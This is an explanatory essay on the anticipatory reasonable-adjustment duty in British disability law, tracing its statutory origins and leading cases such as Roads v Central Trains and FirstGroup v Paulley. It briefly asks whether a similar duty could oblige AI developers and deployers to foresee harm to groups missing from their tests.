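# Anticipatory duties in disability law as a model for AI deployment obligations

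## What is an anticipatory duty?

An anticipatory duty is a legal duty to look for barriers facing a group of people, and to reduce them, before any member of the group asks or complains. The clearest example comes from British disability law. A shop with a step at its door must consider who cannot get in and take reasonable measures to help them, even if no wheelchair user has ever visited. Adding a ramp only after a wheelchair user has been unable to get in is too late. British shops have had this duty since October 1999.

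In British law, a reasonable adjustment is a change, such as adding a ramp, that someone can reasonably be required to make to avoid a disadvantage linked to disability. The duty to make one can be reactive or anticipatory. A reactive duty begins only when the duty-holder knows, or ought to know, that a particular person is at a disadvantage. An anticipatory duty begins as soon as the duty-holder ought to foresee that a broad group, such as wheelchair users or deaf people, might be disadvantaged.

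Lawson and Orchard (2021) explain in *The Anticipatory Reasonable Adjustment Duty* how Britain's main discrimination statute, the Equality Act 2010, assigns both reactive and anticipatory duties. Employers and landlords have the reactive duty. Service providers and bodies that exercise public functions, such as policing, licensing or deciding benefit claims, have the anticipatory one. Schools and universities also have the anticipatory duty, under a separate part of the Act.

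There is some logic in applying the anticipatory duty to shops but not to employers. An employer can ask its staff and applicants what they need, while a shop serves the general public and is least likely to hear from the people it shuts out. But an inaccessible office also puts people off applying, and Lawson has argued that Parliament should have extended the duty to employers in the 2010 Act.

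An employer who did not know of a worker's disability, and could not reasonably have known, has no duty to adjust anything. Under the *Draft Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026), whose text is now in force, a service provider has a duty whether or not it knows that a given customer is disabled, and even if it has no disabled customers. This statutory code, the Services Code, comes from the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which regulates equality law in Britain. Courts must take the code into account where it is relevant, though it is not itself law.

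In one of the EHRC's examples, a man with a visual impairment receives letters about his welfare benefits in ordinary print. Each time, he telephones to ask for Braille and the office sends it, but its software cannot record that he needs Braille, so the next letter comes in print again. In the EHRC's view, the office may have broken the law even though it granted every request, because it should have foreseen that people with visual impairments would need a way to state their needs once.

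The EHRC expects providers to think about kinds of disability and the barriers that go with them, but not to foresee the needs of every individual. This is still a broad task, because the Act covers any physical or mental impairment with a long-term effect on everyday activities that is more than minor or trivial. Epilepsy and depression can count as well as blindness. People with the same impairment can also have different needs. For example, a "no dogs" rule excludes blind people who use guide dogs but doesn't affect those who use white canes. The anticipatory duty also has a reactive part, since it may become reasonable to make an adjustment for a customer who points out a difficulty that the provider had not foreseen.

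The duty's focus on groups can help or hinder an individual's claim. Williams (2026) used the guide dog example again in *Asiimwe v Lambeth*, a High Court judgment about a London council's treatment of a disabled homeless man. If an organisation bans dogs and makes no exception, the first blind person it turns away has a good claim, without having to show that anyone else was turned away. If the organisation did take reasonable steps for guide dog users in general, a mistake by one member of staff does not by itself breach the duty. The person turned away may have some other claim, and the mistake may turn out to be evidence that the steps were inadequate.

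### How the duty arose

The idea of an anticipatory duty to make reasonable adjustments grew out of the plural "disabled persons" in the services part of the *Disability Discrimination Act 1995*. No Act of Parliament calls the duty "anticipatory". Under the employment part of the 1995 Act, an employer had to act when its arrangements or premises put "the disabled person concerned", a job applicant or employee, at a substantial disadvantage. The employer had no duty if it could not reasonably have known of the disability. Under the services part, a provider had to take reasonable steps when a practice made it impossible or unreasonably difficult for "disabled persons" to use the service.

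Neither part mentions foresight. The National Disability Council, which drafted the first code of practice on services, inferred the need for it from the plural wording. It reasoned that a provider who owes the duty to disabled persons owes it to disabled people at large, and so owes it before any one of them appears. In *DDA*, a guide for employers, White (1999), a member of the Council, explained that providers had to plan ahead whether or not they already had disabled customers, and had to keep their plans under review as experience and technology changed. Individuals could still sue. White wrote that the government wanted to encourage "wider, systemic change", and that the duty partly made up for the lack of a ban on indirect discrimination in the 1995 Act.

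The government brought the services duties in slowly. From December 1996 service providers could not treat disabled people less favourably for a reason related to disability. From October 1999 they had to change obstructive policies, supply aids (White gives a temporary ramp as an example) and find other ways of serving people who could not get into a building. They did not have to consider altering the building until 2004. The 1995 Act also did not at first cover education, travel on transport vehicles, most private clubs, or official decisions such as those on planning permission. A further Act in 2005 extended the law to public functions.

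In 2004 the Court of Appeal accepted the Council's reading in *Roads v Central Trains*, a wheelchair user's case about access to a railway platform. The court might well have rejected it, because a plural noun is weak support for so demanding a duty.

By 2010 the duty was settled, but the Equality Act passed that year, which replaced the 1995 Act everywhere except Northern Ireland, obscures it. Section 20 sets out every adjustment duty in terms of "a disabled person", in the singular. A reader has to turn to Schedule 2 to learn that in services and public functions those words mean "disabled persons generally". Lawson and Orchard doubt that anyone could have hidden the duty better on purpose. In 2019 the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee counted two British equality duties that call for a proactive approach and missed this one, although it had stressed the duty's importance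 in a report two years earlier.

Lawson (2025) judges in *Accessibility and the Limits of the Equality Act 2010* that the framework is still substantially the same as in 1995. The EHRC's guidance, the *Equality Act 2010 Code of Practice for Services, Public Functions and Associations* (2026), replaced the 2011 edition on 5 August 2026. A Supreme Court ruling on the legal meaning of sex prompted the update, and Business Wales (2026) told firms in *Services Code of Practice comes into force* that the new code creates no new obligations.

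Few other legal systems have anything like Britain's anticipatory duty, though Norway has a similar one. In 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have required access for disabled people "by anticipation", but the proposal failed. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Britain ratified in 2009, obliges states to make services and buildings accessible in advance. Its separate right to "reasonable accommodation" begins only when a particular person needs something, as the British duty on employers does. British law is unusual because it puts the duty to act in advance into discrimination law, where a disabled person can take a shop to court over it.

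### Two neighbouring duties

British law has two other tools that deal with disadvantage to groups. The ban on indirect discrimination prohibits rules that apply to everyone but put one group at a disadvantage, unless they can be justified. The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have due regard to equality when they make decisions.

| | Anticipatory adjustment duty | Indirect discrimination | Public sector equality duty |
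|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Service providers, bodies with public functions, schools and universities, larger associations | All of these, and also employers and landlords | Public bodies only |
| Who is protected | Disabled people | Groups sharing almost any protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability | Groups sharing a protected characteristic |
| What counts | Outcome: whether the duty-holder took the reasonable steps | Outcome: whether the rule harms the group, and whether there is a good enough reason for it | Process: whether the body properly considered equality |
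| Are statistics needed? | No | Sometimes | No |

The anticipatory duty and the ban on indirect discrimination often apply to the same facts. The EHRC describes a law firm whose website has all its text embedded in graphics, so that people with visual impairments cannot enlarge the words or have software read them aloud. The firm meant no harm, but that is no defence to either claim. It can defend an indirect discrimination claim by arguing that the design was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A failure to make a reasonable adjustment cannot be justified, so there the firm can argue only that the adjustment was not reasonable to expect. In practice the arguments will overlap, since cost and practicality bear on both, and the EHRC warns that a provider that has not made reasonable adjustments will find it hard to show that its rule was proportionate.

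The bigger difference is in proof. To show how a formal comparison works, the EHRC imagines a council that opens a hall for residents' meetings only on Friday evenings. The ward has 5,000 residents, of whom 1,000 are Jewish, and at least 500 of those hold Orthodox beliefs that prevent them from attending on Friday evenings. The census provides most of the evidence that at least half of the Jewish residents cannot use the hall, compared with very few of the other 4,000. The council must therefore justify the timetable or change it.

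Often no such figures exist, or the group is too small for them to mean much. Courts can then infer the disadvantage from the rule itself, from the claimant's own case or from an expert. Even so, Lawson and Orchard count freedom from statistical complexity among the main advantages of the anticipatory duty. Nobody needs a survey to know that steps stop wheelchair users. This matters most for small groups, which can be easy to foresee even when they are too small to produce a statistically significant result.

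The public sector equality duty is also forward-looking, but it applies to how a decision is made rather than to its result. A council could study how a new policy will affect disabled residents, record its reasons carefully, leave a barrier in place and still have shown due regard. It would breach the anticipatory duty, however, if a reasonable step would have removed the barrier. An organisation can also meet the anticipatory duty without planning, because a judge deciding a reasonable adjustment claim considers substance rather than how the organisation reached its decision, as Fordham held in a 2021 High Court judgment that Williams quotes. A shopkeeper whose door happens to be level with the pavement therefore complies without having thought about wheelchair users. The anticipatory duty makes organisations liable for barriers they could reasonably have removed, and careful planning is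 mainly a way to avoid that liability.

Another EHRC example shows the limits of the anticipatory duty. A council uses an algorithm to help find housing benefit fraud. The algorithm picks out one postcode, where many residents are of Bangladeshi heritage, and the council's extra checks there delay applications. Unless the council can justify the checks, those residents may have a claim for indirect discrimination, as may a white Irish neighbour who suffers the same delay. The council must also have had due regard to equality. But it had no anticipatory duty towards the Bangladeshi residents as such, because that duty protects only disabled people.

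American law partly achieves the same result by other means. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act 1973 bars disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and the Americans with Disabilities Act 1990 extends the ban to employers, state and local government, and businesses open to the public. The 1990 Act uses the term "reasonable accommodation" for employment and "reasonable modification" for public services and businesses. Lawson and Orchard treat reasonable modification as the American equivalent of the anticipatory duty.

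In the benefit fraud example, the council is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system to serve people or make decisions about them. The developer is whoever built the system, and one company can be both. Developers often test on data in which some groups barely appear, and may not learn of harm to those groups until someone complains. British disability law has already dealt with a similar problem in shops, stations and benefit offices, though it initially left out manufacturers and designers who did not serve the public directly. Could a similar duty require developers and deployers to anticipate harm to the groups missing from their tests?

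## What does the British duty require, step by step?

A disabled person who sues under the anticipatory duty has to answer several questions about other people before the court considers their own experience. The order of those questions comes from *Roads v Central Trains* (2004), in which the Court of Appeal accepted that the services duty is anticipatory. The case's simple facts illustrate most of the test.

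Keith Roads, who uses an electric wheelchair, visited Thetford, in Norfolk, by train from Norwich. Trains back to Norwich left from platform 1, across the track from the ticket office, and he could not use the footbridge. The only other way across was a half-mile route along Station Lane, which was very difficult in a wheelchair, according to isurv's case summary for surveyors, *Roads v Central Trains Ltd*. Roads asked Central Trains to pay for an adapted taxi to drive him round, which would have had to come from elsewhere because Thetford had none that could carry him. The company answered that he could take a train west to Ely, cross the line safely there and catch a train back towards Norwich. Taylor, who reported the case for *Community Care*, put this detour at an hour in the wrong direction. In March 2004 the county court in Norwich sided with the company.

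Later judges turned the reasoning in *Roads* into a checklist. A 2009 case against Liverpool City Council produced six questions, which the Court of Appeal went on to use. The sixth, whether the organisation could justify its failure, has gone, because the 2010 Act has no such defence. As Williams explained in *Asiimwe*, the others still show the order in which a court should proceed. Widened to cover every kind of barrier in the Act, they are roughly these:

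1. Does the organisation have a practice or a physical feature that could get in disabled people's way, or does it lack an aid that they need?
2. Does this put a class of disabled people at a substantial disadvantage?
3. What steps is it reasonable to require of the organisation to avoid that disadvantage?
4. Has the organisation failed to take those steps?
5. Did the failure affect the claimant?

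### Practices, physical features and aids

Section 29(7) of the Equality Act 2010 imposes the duty on anyone who provides a service to the public, paid or unpaid, or exercises a public function. A few activities are exempt, including law-making and the work of judges, and special rules apply to some vehicles.

Section 20 of the *Equality Act 2010* sets out the duty as three requirements. One requires an organisation to adjust any "provision, criterion or practice" that puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled. The phrase covers almost any rule or way of doing things, such as a "no dogs" rule or a policy of sending letters only in ordinary print. The adjustment may be as simple as telling staff to waive the rule. The EHRC says the change often takes little more than the courtesy most businesses already show their customers.

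An organisation must also deal with physical features such as steps, doors, counters, lighting and furniture. It can remove the feature, alter it or provide a reasonable way round it. Schedule 2 also allows a reasonable alternative method of providing the service, but the EHRC treats this as a fallback for barriers the organisation cannot otherwise overcome. Dignity counts as well as convenience, so a gym whose changing room is up a flight of stairs is unlikely to comply by inviting members with mobility impairments to change in a corner of the gym.

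Finally, an organisation must take reasonable steps to provide auxiliary aids and services, meaning extra equipment or help such as a portable ramp, an induction loop or a sign language interpreter. Because the barrier is the lack of an aid or service, the court asks whether disabled people would be at a substantial disadvantage without it.

If a practice or a missing aid makes information hard to use, the reasonable steps include providing that information in an accessible format. The organisation also cannot charge disabled people for its adjustments. A library that runs a free writing class but charges a participant with a visual impairment for enlarging the handouts is probably breaking the law.

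In *Roads* the barrier was a physical feature, the footbridge, and the taxi was a way round it.

### Which disabled people?

Under Schedule 2 to the *Equality Act 2010*, "a disabled person" in section 20 means "disabled persons generally". This affects both when the duty begins and what it requires. The duty begins when a practice puts disabled persons generally at a disadvantage, so the organisation must take steps to avoid that general disadvantage. A court must therefore consider steps that would help the group, and it makes an error of law if it begins with what the particular claimant needed.

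That was the county court's mistake at Thetford. Lord Justice Sedley, who gave the leading judgment on appeal, held that the judge should have asked two questions about wheelchair users as a class before turning to Roads:

- Is it impossible or unreasonably difficult for wheelchair users to reach platform 1 by Station Lane?
- If so, has Central Trains taken reasonable steps to give wheelchair users another way of getting there?

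Sedley took "disabled persons generally" to mean people with one or more kinds of disability, since hardly any barrier obstructs all disabled people. He noted that the footbridge was unlikely to be an insuperable problem for blind passengers. He thought courts should usually look at people with the same kind of disability as the claimant. It is enough for the barrier to have a significant impact on, say, wheelchair users as a class, even if it does not defeat most of them. A court can also define the class by what people need instead of by their impairment. In *Asiimwe*, the class was disabled people who required carers.

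The disadvantage must be "substantial", which the Act defines as only more than minor or trivial. The claimant in *Roads* faced a harder test, because the 1995 Act applied only where a feature made it "impossible or unreasonably difficult" for disabled people to use the service. Lawson and Orchard nevertheless think the 2010 changes did not significantly affect the duty's substance.

The Act defines disadvantage for public functions, since people do not always choose to deal with the state. For someone applying for a benefit, such as a grant, it means a substantial disadvantage in getting that benefit. For someone subject to a power, such as a person under arrest, it means an "unreasonably adverse experience".

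A rule can fail this test even though it applies to everyone. In an example from the EHRC, a public body assesses claims for a sickness benefit with a questionnaire that all applicants fill in themselves. Some people with severe mental health conditions have little insight into their condition or cannot describe it properly, and they may find the form confusing and stressful. The official who decides the claim may then have incomplete or false information and be less likely to award the benefit. The body therefore has a duty to adjust the process.

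Sedley said that judges deciding whether a class is at a disadvantage should rely on their own appraisal of the situation, with an expert's help where appropriate, and should not demand detailed statistics. At Thetford nobody had to count the wheelchair users who had tried Station Lane or measure how long they took. Sedley was satisfied that a judge who had asked the right question would have found significant difficulty for wheelchair users as a class. This approach works well when a judge can picture the barrier, as with a footbridge. The questionnaire is harder to judge by common sense, so an expert might be more useful there.

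### Which steps are reasonable?

Sedley's second question was whether Central Trains had done enough for wheelchair users. Out-Law reported that, in his view, the 1995 Act aimed to give disabled people access as close as reasonably possible to what the public normally gets, not just some kind of access. He took this standard from a church court's judgment. Other passengers at Thetford crossed a footbridge, so sending wheelchair users to Ely and back fell far short of that standard, and paying for an adapted taxi was a reasonable step. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal.

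The test is objective, so the court decides for itself what was reasonable, and the organisation's sincere belief that it had done enough is no defence. The duty is to take such steps as it is reasonable "to have to take". The words "to have to" limit the duty to what a court can fairly demand, which may be less than a generous organisation would do.

The Act does not list any factors for deciding this. The Services Code does, though the list is not exhaustive:

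- whether the step would be effective in overcoming the disadvantage;
- how practicable it is;
- what it would cost, in money and otherwise;
- how much disruption it would cause;
- how large the organisation's resources are;
- how much it has already spent on adjustments;
- whether financial or other help is available.

The 2026 edition of the code keeps this list almost unchanged from the 2011 edition, which courts had been quoting. Ministers revoked the old edition on the day the new *Code of Practice for Services, Public Functions and Associations* came into force, so that two conflicting codes would never apply at once. Earlier judgments, including *Asiimwe*, use the old paragraph numbers.

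None of the factors has a fixed weight, so a small shop and a large one can have different obligations to address the same barrier. The EHRC thinks it is likely to be reasonable for a large shopping centre to turn one unit into a sensory room, where people with conditions such as autism can feel calmer. In a small precinct owned by independent traders, the cost might make the same room unreasonable. The EHRC also gives the example of a small retailer with two shops near each other, only one of which is fully accessible. If the retailer cannot afford to adapt both, and customers with mobility impairments can easily reach the accessible shop and get the same services there, the retailer is unlikely to be breaking the law.

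Organisations have some choice in how they comply. In *Rowley*, a 2021 case about sign language at government briefings, Fordham accepted that service providers have "latitude" to offer a reasonable alternative to the step that the claimant wanted. But in the EHRC's view, an organisation that could reasonably remove or reduce a disadvantage cannot choose a less effective step instead. An aid must also work in practice. If a conference organiser hires sign language interpreters but gives deaf delegates no chance to sit where they can see the interpreters, it has not made the conference accessible to those delegates.

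### Where the duty stops

Schedule 2 sets two firm limits. A service provider never has to take a step that would fundamentally alter the nature of its service, or of its trade or profession. A bookshop, for example, might have to read the back cover of a novel to a blind customer, but presumably would not have to start recording audiobooks. A body exercising a public function never has to do anything it has no power to do. If no reasonable step exists, the organisation can also leave things as they are, but the EHRC expects this to be rare.

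Other people's property rights can delay an adjustment without ending the duty. A business whose lease forbids alterations cannot rely on the lease alone, because the Act lets it apply to the landlord in writing, and the landlord must not refuse unreasonably. If the landlord refuses, the business or a disabled person with an interest in the alteration can ask a court to overrule the refusal. Where another binding agreement, such as a mortgage, requires someone's consent to the alteration, it is always reasonable to expect the organisation to ask for consent, but never reasonable to expect it to make the alteration before getting it.

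The duty does not require anyone to foresee every individual's needs. Sedley said Parliament framed it in the plural for this reason, since a train company cannot anticipate each passenger but can think about features that obstruct people with impaired mobility or sight. The 2026 code treats help for a particular customer who explains a difficulty as a separate component, a continuing duty to make adjustments in individual cases, and cites a 2018 Court of Appeal judgment for it. The basis for this component in the Act is not obvious, since Schedule 2 makes all three requirements plural. Williams did not have to settle the matter in *Asiimwe*, because the claimant had asked only for adjustments that would help everyone in his position.

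The duty also continues after an organisation has met it. A step that was once enough may stop being enough. The EHRC describes a large sports complex that lets in assistance dogs and gives their owners a tour to learn the routes. When building work changes the routes, the tour no longer helps, and the complex has to offer something else, such as help from staff. A step that was once unreasonable can also become reasonable. In another EHRC example, a library reasonably decides against text-to-speech software for its public computers because the software is expensive and does not work very well. When the library replaces the computers years later, the software is good and affordable, so the library would probably have to provide it.

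### Who can sue?

A café breaches the duty if it could reasonably provide a ramp and does not, even if no wheelchair user has visited yet. But a wheelchair user can sue only after the step at the door has put them at a disadvantage.

Schedule 2 makes section 20 refer to disabled persons generally, but it does not change section 21. Under section 21, an organisation discriminates against "a disabled person" if it fails to comply with the duty "in relation to that person". A further subsection rules out any other kind of claim for the same failure. In a 2013 case about sickness benefits, the Court of Appeal judge Elias concluded that the duty must be treated as though it did not exist except in a claim of discrimination against at least one disabled person. In a 2017 Supreme Court case about wheelchair spaces on buses, quoted in Cloisters' *First Group v Paulley*, Lady Hale said that the duty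 is owed to disabled persons generally, and "if an individual suffers as a result, then it is discrimination against him".

According to Williams, Parliament left the singular in section 21 because somebody has to hold the right to sue. Without that wording, a duty owed to wheelchair users at large would leave it unclear which of them could go to court when an organisation broke it. Section 21 gives the claim to members of the disadvantaged class whom the failure has affected.

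Sedley called this a double test. The feature must impede people with one or more kinds of disability, and it must also have impeded the claimant. Roads easily met the second part because he had been trying to get to platform 1. The deaf claimant in *Finnigan*, a case about police searches without an interpreter, did not meet it because the failure had done him no harm.

Organisations have to act before anyone suffers, but a claim can begin only after someone has. A barrier may stay in place for years because the people it keeps out go elsewhere or cannot afford to sue.

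### Who has to prove what?

Section 136 partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof. If a court could decide from the facts, in the absence of any other explanation, that an organisation broke the Act, it must find that the organisation did so unless the organisation shows otherwise.

In an adjustment claim, the claimant has to show the disadvantage and name at least one adjustment that might have avoided it. The organisation must then prove either that the adjustment was not reasonable or that it had already been made. The suggestion can be fairly general, as long as the organisation can understand what it would involve and assess whether it could reasonably do it. The claimant need not have thought of the adjustment at the time, only by the hearing.

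Claimants also do not have to prove how the organisation treats other disabled people. Counsel for the claimant in *Asiimwe* worried that someone who experiences a failure usually cannot know whether it was a single mistake or part of a pattern. Williams answered that the claimant does not need to know, because the organisation must show that it took reasonable steps for the whole class.

The claimant's choice of adjustment still matters, because a court decides whether the adjustments the claimant has named are reasonable and has no general power to devise a better one. Roads named the taxi, but if he had asked only for something extravagant, such as a new bridge with lifts, he might have lost, even though a taxi would have been reasonable.

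Once the burden has shifted, an organisation that has never thought about the barrier can still win if its arrangements turn out to be good enough. But it will have to find evidence after the event about the cost, practicality and effectiveness of a step it never considered.

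## How have British courts enforced the duty?

In 2009 the Royal Bank of Scotland had to justify refusing to install a lift that it had never seriously considered. Its main branch in Sheffield was a nineteenth-century listed building with stone steps at every entrance and cash machines too high to reach from a wheelchair. David Allen, a teenager with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, opened an account there but could not get in. The bank offered him internet and telephone banking and the use of other branches. It also suggested NatWest branches, but NatWest staff turned him away because they did not accept Royal Bank of Scotland cards. In 2006 an employee helped him fill in the forms for a savings account in the street outside the main branch.

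Richard Owen, an expert instructed by both sides, recommended a platform lift in the banking hall. The lift would take up one of the branch's eight interview rooms, and the bank had rejected a similar scheme for that reason in about 2002. In January 2009 a county court judge declared that the bank had discriminated against Allen, awarded him £6,500 for injury to feelings and gave the bank until the end of September to install Owen's lift.

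The bank appealed against the order but not the award. Much of the Court of Appeal's judgment, reported in full in Estates Gazette's *Allen v Royal Bank of Scotland Group plc*, concerns what service a branch provides. The bank's barrister divided the service into six parts: paying in money, withdrawing cash, checking balances, transferring money, opening accounts and getting advice. Allen could do each of these elsewhere or by other means, so the barrister argued that he had lost access to a building but not to a service. Lord Justice Dyson disagreed. He said the service was banking at the main branch, and dealing with someone across a counter was an important part of it. The bank evidently thought so too, since it kept some 2,300 branches. The alternatives could be enough only if there was no reasonable way to get wheelchair users into the building.

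Owen's lift was a reasonable way to provide access. The bank objected only to losing an interview room, and nobody there had costed that loss or considered making the other rooms smaller. It did not argue that the work, which The Independent put at £200,000, was too expensive, or that the lift was unsafe or technically unsound. The county court judge was wrong to treat the bank's failure to consider the lift as discrimination in itself, which Dyson called a non sequitur. But because of that failure, the bank had no evidence that requiring the lift was unreasonable, so it lost the appeal. Estates Gazette reported this as probably the first case in which a court had granted an injunction requiring a service provider to alter its premises, and such orders have remained rare.

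### Buses and briefings

The lift inconvenienced only the bank, but making room for one passenger on a bus can mean moving another. In February 2012 Doug Paulley, who uses a wheelchair, tried to board the 9.40 from Wetherby to Leeds. A woman with a sleeping child in a pushchair was in the wheelchair space. The driver asked her to move, but she said the pushchair did not fold, and he did nothing more, in line with the policy of the bus company, FirstGroup. Paulley offered to fold his wheelchair and take an ordinary seat, but the driver had no safe way to secure the folded wheelchair. Paulley took the next bus, missed his train and arrived an hour late to meet his parents for lunch in Stalybridge.

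The trial judge awarded Paulley £5,500, holding that FirstGroup should have required other passengers to give up the wheelchair space and, if they refused, to get off the bus. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. In the UK Supreme Court's *FirstGroup Plc v Paulley* (2017), Lord Neuberger, who gave the lead judgment, agreed that the trial judge had asked for too much. A step can be unreasonable because of its effect on third parties, and the person in the space might also be disabled or be taking small children to an urgent hospital appointment. Drivers who tried to remove people would risk confrontation and even violence. Neuberger also accepted FirstGroup's polite notice asking passengers to give up the space, since the company's evidence was that friendly notices worked better than stern ones.

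But he held that a driver should not give up after asking once. If the driver thinks a refusal is unreasonable, and the passenger could move elsewhere on the bus, the driver should turn the request into a requirement. If that fails, the driver should consider stopping for a few minutes to put pressure on the passenger, especially if the bus is running early. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Wheelchair user denied bus access fails in damages appeal* (2017), all seven justices agreed that the company's policy should have gone further.

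Paulley still received no damages. Neuberger held that a claimant must show at least a real prospect that the adjustment would have made a difference. The trial judge had decided the case on the stricter policy, so he had made no finding on whether a firmer driver would have persuaded the woman to move. The justices held by four to three that they could not award damages without that finding. Neuberger conceded that this made the ruling on the policy somewhat hypothetical, but he thought bus companies needed to know what to tell their drivers.

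*Rowley*, the 2021 case about government briefings, also ended in a partial win. During the Covid-19 pandemic the BBC broadcast the briefings live, usually with a British Sign Language (BSL) interpreter on screen, but it showed no interpreter at two briefings that scientific advisers gave without ministers. The claimant, a profoundly deaf BSL user, complained about those two and about the general lack of an interpreter on the platform beside the speakers. As Williams recounts in *Asiimwe*, the claim succeeded only for the two briefings. This fits with the freedom that the judge, Fordham, gave service providers to choose between reasonable methods. An interpreter on screen could be an alternative to one on the platform, but at the two briefings deaf viewers had neither.

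### Police officers and planning

The police owe the duty even when they use force on someone. The claimant in the Court of Appeal's *ZH v The Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2013) was a severely autistic and epileptic boy of 16 who could not communicate by speech. In September 2008 carers from his school took him to see a swimming pool in Acton, where he stood at the edge staring at the water for about 40 minutes. A carer warned a lifeguard that he would jump in if anyone touched him. The manager called the police and wrongly said that the boy was getting aggressive. An officer touched him gently on the back, and he jumped in. Lifeguards and officers lifted him out, and as many as seven officers then restrained him. They put him in handcuffs and leg restraints and shut him, soaking wet, in the cage of a police van. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder and his epilepsy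 became worse.

The Metropolitan Police accepted that they had a duty to adjust their usual approach to restraint, which lets officers use more force as a person resists more. They denied that any of the adjustments ZH's lawyers proposed was reasonable. The trial judge thought all of them were, and several amounted to consulting the carers first. On appeal the police argued that the duty could not begin until officers were about to use restraint, and that officers could not plan ahead in a fast-moving situation. Dyson, by now Master of the Rolls, the head of the civil side of the Court of Appeal, rejected this. He said the duty was continuing, and that these officers, though not doctors, knew before they restrained the boy that he was autistic and epileptic. ZH kept his £28,250 in damages. According to Mental Health Law Online's *ZH v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, £5,000 of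 this was for the disability discrimination, and most of the rest was for the psychological injury and the epilepsy.

*ZH* gives only limited guidance on planning ahead. The campaign group Liberty and the EHRC, both intervening, argued that police forces should have arrangements in place for disabled people at risk, and that autism was not too rare for this to be reasonable. Dyson saw no need to define how far the duty went. The police lost because of what officers failed to ask on the day about a boy they knew was autistic.

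Dyson addressed planning directly eight months later, in the Court of Appeal's *Finnigan v Chief Constable of Northumbria Police* (2013). Officers had searched the home of Bryan Finnigan, who is profoundly deaf, three times without a BSL interpreter, although interpreters had attended earlier searches. The court first had to decide what the force's normal practice was. The trial judge had described it as trying to communicate effectively. Dyson pointed out that such a practice could hardly ever disadvantage deaf people, because it describes the aim and leaves out the method. In practice, the officers spoke English. A court must describe the practice as it stands before any adjustment, because otherwise it will find no disadvantage to correct.

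The force could not show that it had any general arrangements for deaf people. One officer said he was trained to treat everyone as an individual, and another could not recall an operation in which anyone had considered bringing an interpreter. Dyson held that improvising for each person could not satisfy a duty to plan for a class of people. He accepted that officers skilled in lip-reading and sign language, rather than an interpreter at every search, might be enough for some deaf people, provided that the force had made this arrangement for them as a class.

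Finnigan still lost, because the force's failure to plan for deaf people had not harmed him. The trial judge had found that he and the officers understood each other during two of the searches, and that during the third he had turned his head away so that he could not lip-read. He had also managed to sell cannabis to undercover officers without an interpreter.

In *MM*, later in 2013, the government tried to use a similar difference between class and individual as a defence. Two claimants with mental health problems had applied for a sickness benefit. They argued that the assessment, which usually included a face-to-face interview, put people with such problems at a substantial disadvantage. As Williams explains, the government replied that even if this was true of the class, it was not true of these two claimants, whom officials treated differently because they regarded them as suicide risks.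 Elias rejected the argument on the facts because the special treatment did not fully overlap with the adjustment the claimants wanted. One affected person can therefore challenge a national process, but the court will check that the process did affect that person.

### A student with social anxiety

*University of Bristol v Abrahart* (2024) raised the opposite difficulty, because the university knew a great deal about one student. Natasha Abrahart, a second-year physics student, had social anxiety. One of her modules included five interviews of up to 25 minutes and a group presentation. *Unleashing the anticipatory reasonable adjustment duty* (Burin and Atrey, 2024) sets out what happened. She left the first interview without speaking and scored zero for three later ones that she did not attend. In December 2017 a senior tutor asked her to see a doctor or the counselling service to get a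 diagnosis and a formal support plan. In February 2018 tutors who believed she had social anxiety contacted the university's disability service, and her housemate told staff that Abrahart had attempted suicide. In March an administrator suggested alternatives to oral assessment, and in April told her that she did not have to speak at the presentation. But nobody changed the form of the assessment or the marking criteria. She died by suicide on 30 April, the day of the presentation.

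Her father sued the university. The county court upheld his claims for failure to make reasonable adjustments, for indirect discrimination and for discrimination arising from disability, which means unfavourable treatment because of something connected with a disability. It dismissed his negligence claim. In February 2024 Mr Justice Linden upheld the discrimination findings in the High Court. He left the negligence question undecided because the answer would not have changed the damages.

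The university's main defence was that speaking was part of what it was testing. The Equality Act does not require universities to adjust a "competence standard", a level of ability that students must show. Linden held that the interviews tested knowledge and understanding, so they were a method of assessment rather than a competence standard. The university's offer to let Abrahart take part without speaking counted heavily against its defence. Linden also held that a university that knows, or should know, of a student's disability cannot wait for a diagnosis or an approved support plan before acting. Waiving the oral assessment, or letting her present to a smaller group, would have been a reasonable step.

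Burin and Atrey object that this confuses the anticipatory duty with a reactive one. In education, as in services, the anticipatory duty is owed to disabled people generally. They give the example of a lecturer who adds subtitles to film clips, which helps deaf students whether or not any have enrolled. Linden instead found a breach towards one student, starting when the university knew or should have known about her. That is how a reactive duty works, and in their view applying it here makes a breach of the anticipatory duty rather easy to find. They also think the result may be paternalistic, because the duty applied even though Abrahart had declined the offer of not having to speak. People usually expect individual adjustments to come out of a discussion with the person concerned.

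Their objection is stronger against Linden's reasoning than against his result. A university can foresee that some students will have severe social anxiety, and a compulsory interview puts them at a disadvantage as a class. Linden could have reached the same conclusion on that basis, without asking when anyone learned of Abrahart's condition. The charge of paternalism is weaker, because she declined only permission to stay silent at a presentation that would still be marked in the same way.

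The ruling on competence standards may matter more to universities. Burin and Atrey warn that it could open doctoral vivas to challenge, as well as oral exams introduced because students can use generative AI to write their coursework.

### When the system fails one person

Patrick Asiimwe had a stroke in Rwanda in 2018, which affected his memory, sight and mobility. When he returned to Britain, he found that he had lost his flat, and he moved into cramped accommodation with his ex-wife, her new partner and his adult child. In October 2021 he applied to Lambeth council in London as a homeless person. The council accepted that it had to house him temporarily, and decided that he needed to be in the borough or within 30 minutes by public transport of St Thomas' Hospital, where he was having treatment. It provided nothing for three months, then offered him a flat in North Finchley that met neither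 condition, explaining that a place may be suitable for a few days or weeks even if it would not be for longer.

He lived there for nearly 20 months. In November 2022 he asked the council to reassess the flat. It did so in June 2023 and agreed that the flat was unsuitable. That month he also applied for judicial review, a procedure for challenging the decisions of public bodies. A judge allowed the case to proceed at the end of August, and a week later the council offered him a suitable home in Lambeth.

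Asiimwe continued with his disability claim. Lambeth was placing 70% of the people to whom it owed interim housing outside the borough. He argued that this disadvantaged disabled people who need carers, and the county court judge agreed, because carers may not be able to keep both caring and doing their jobs. But she held that the council had already taken reasonable steps. Its policy gave disabled people with significant care needs priority for homes in the borough, and it kept a transfer list for people who most urgently needed to move. It could not monitor everyone when about 5,000 people were in temporary accommodation. She regarded the delays in Asiimwe's case as an "ad hoc" failure and dismissed the claim.

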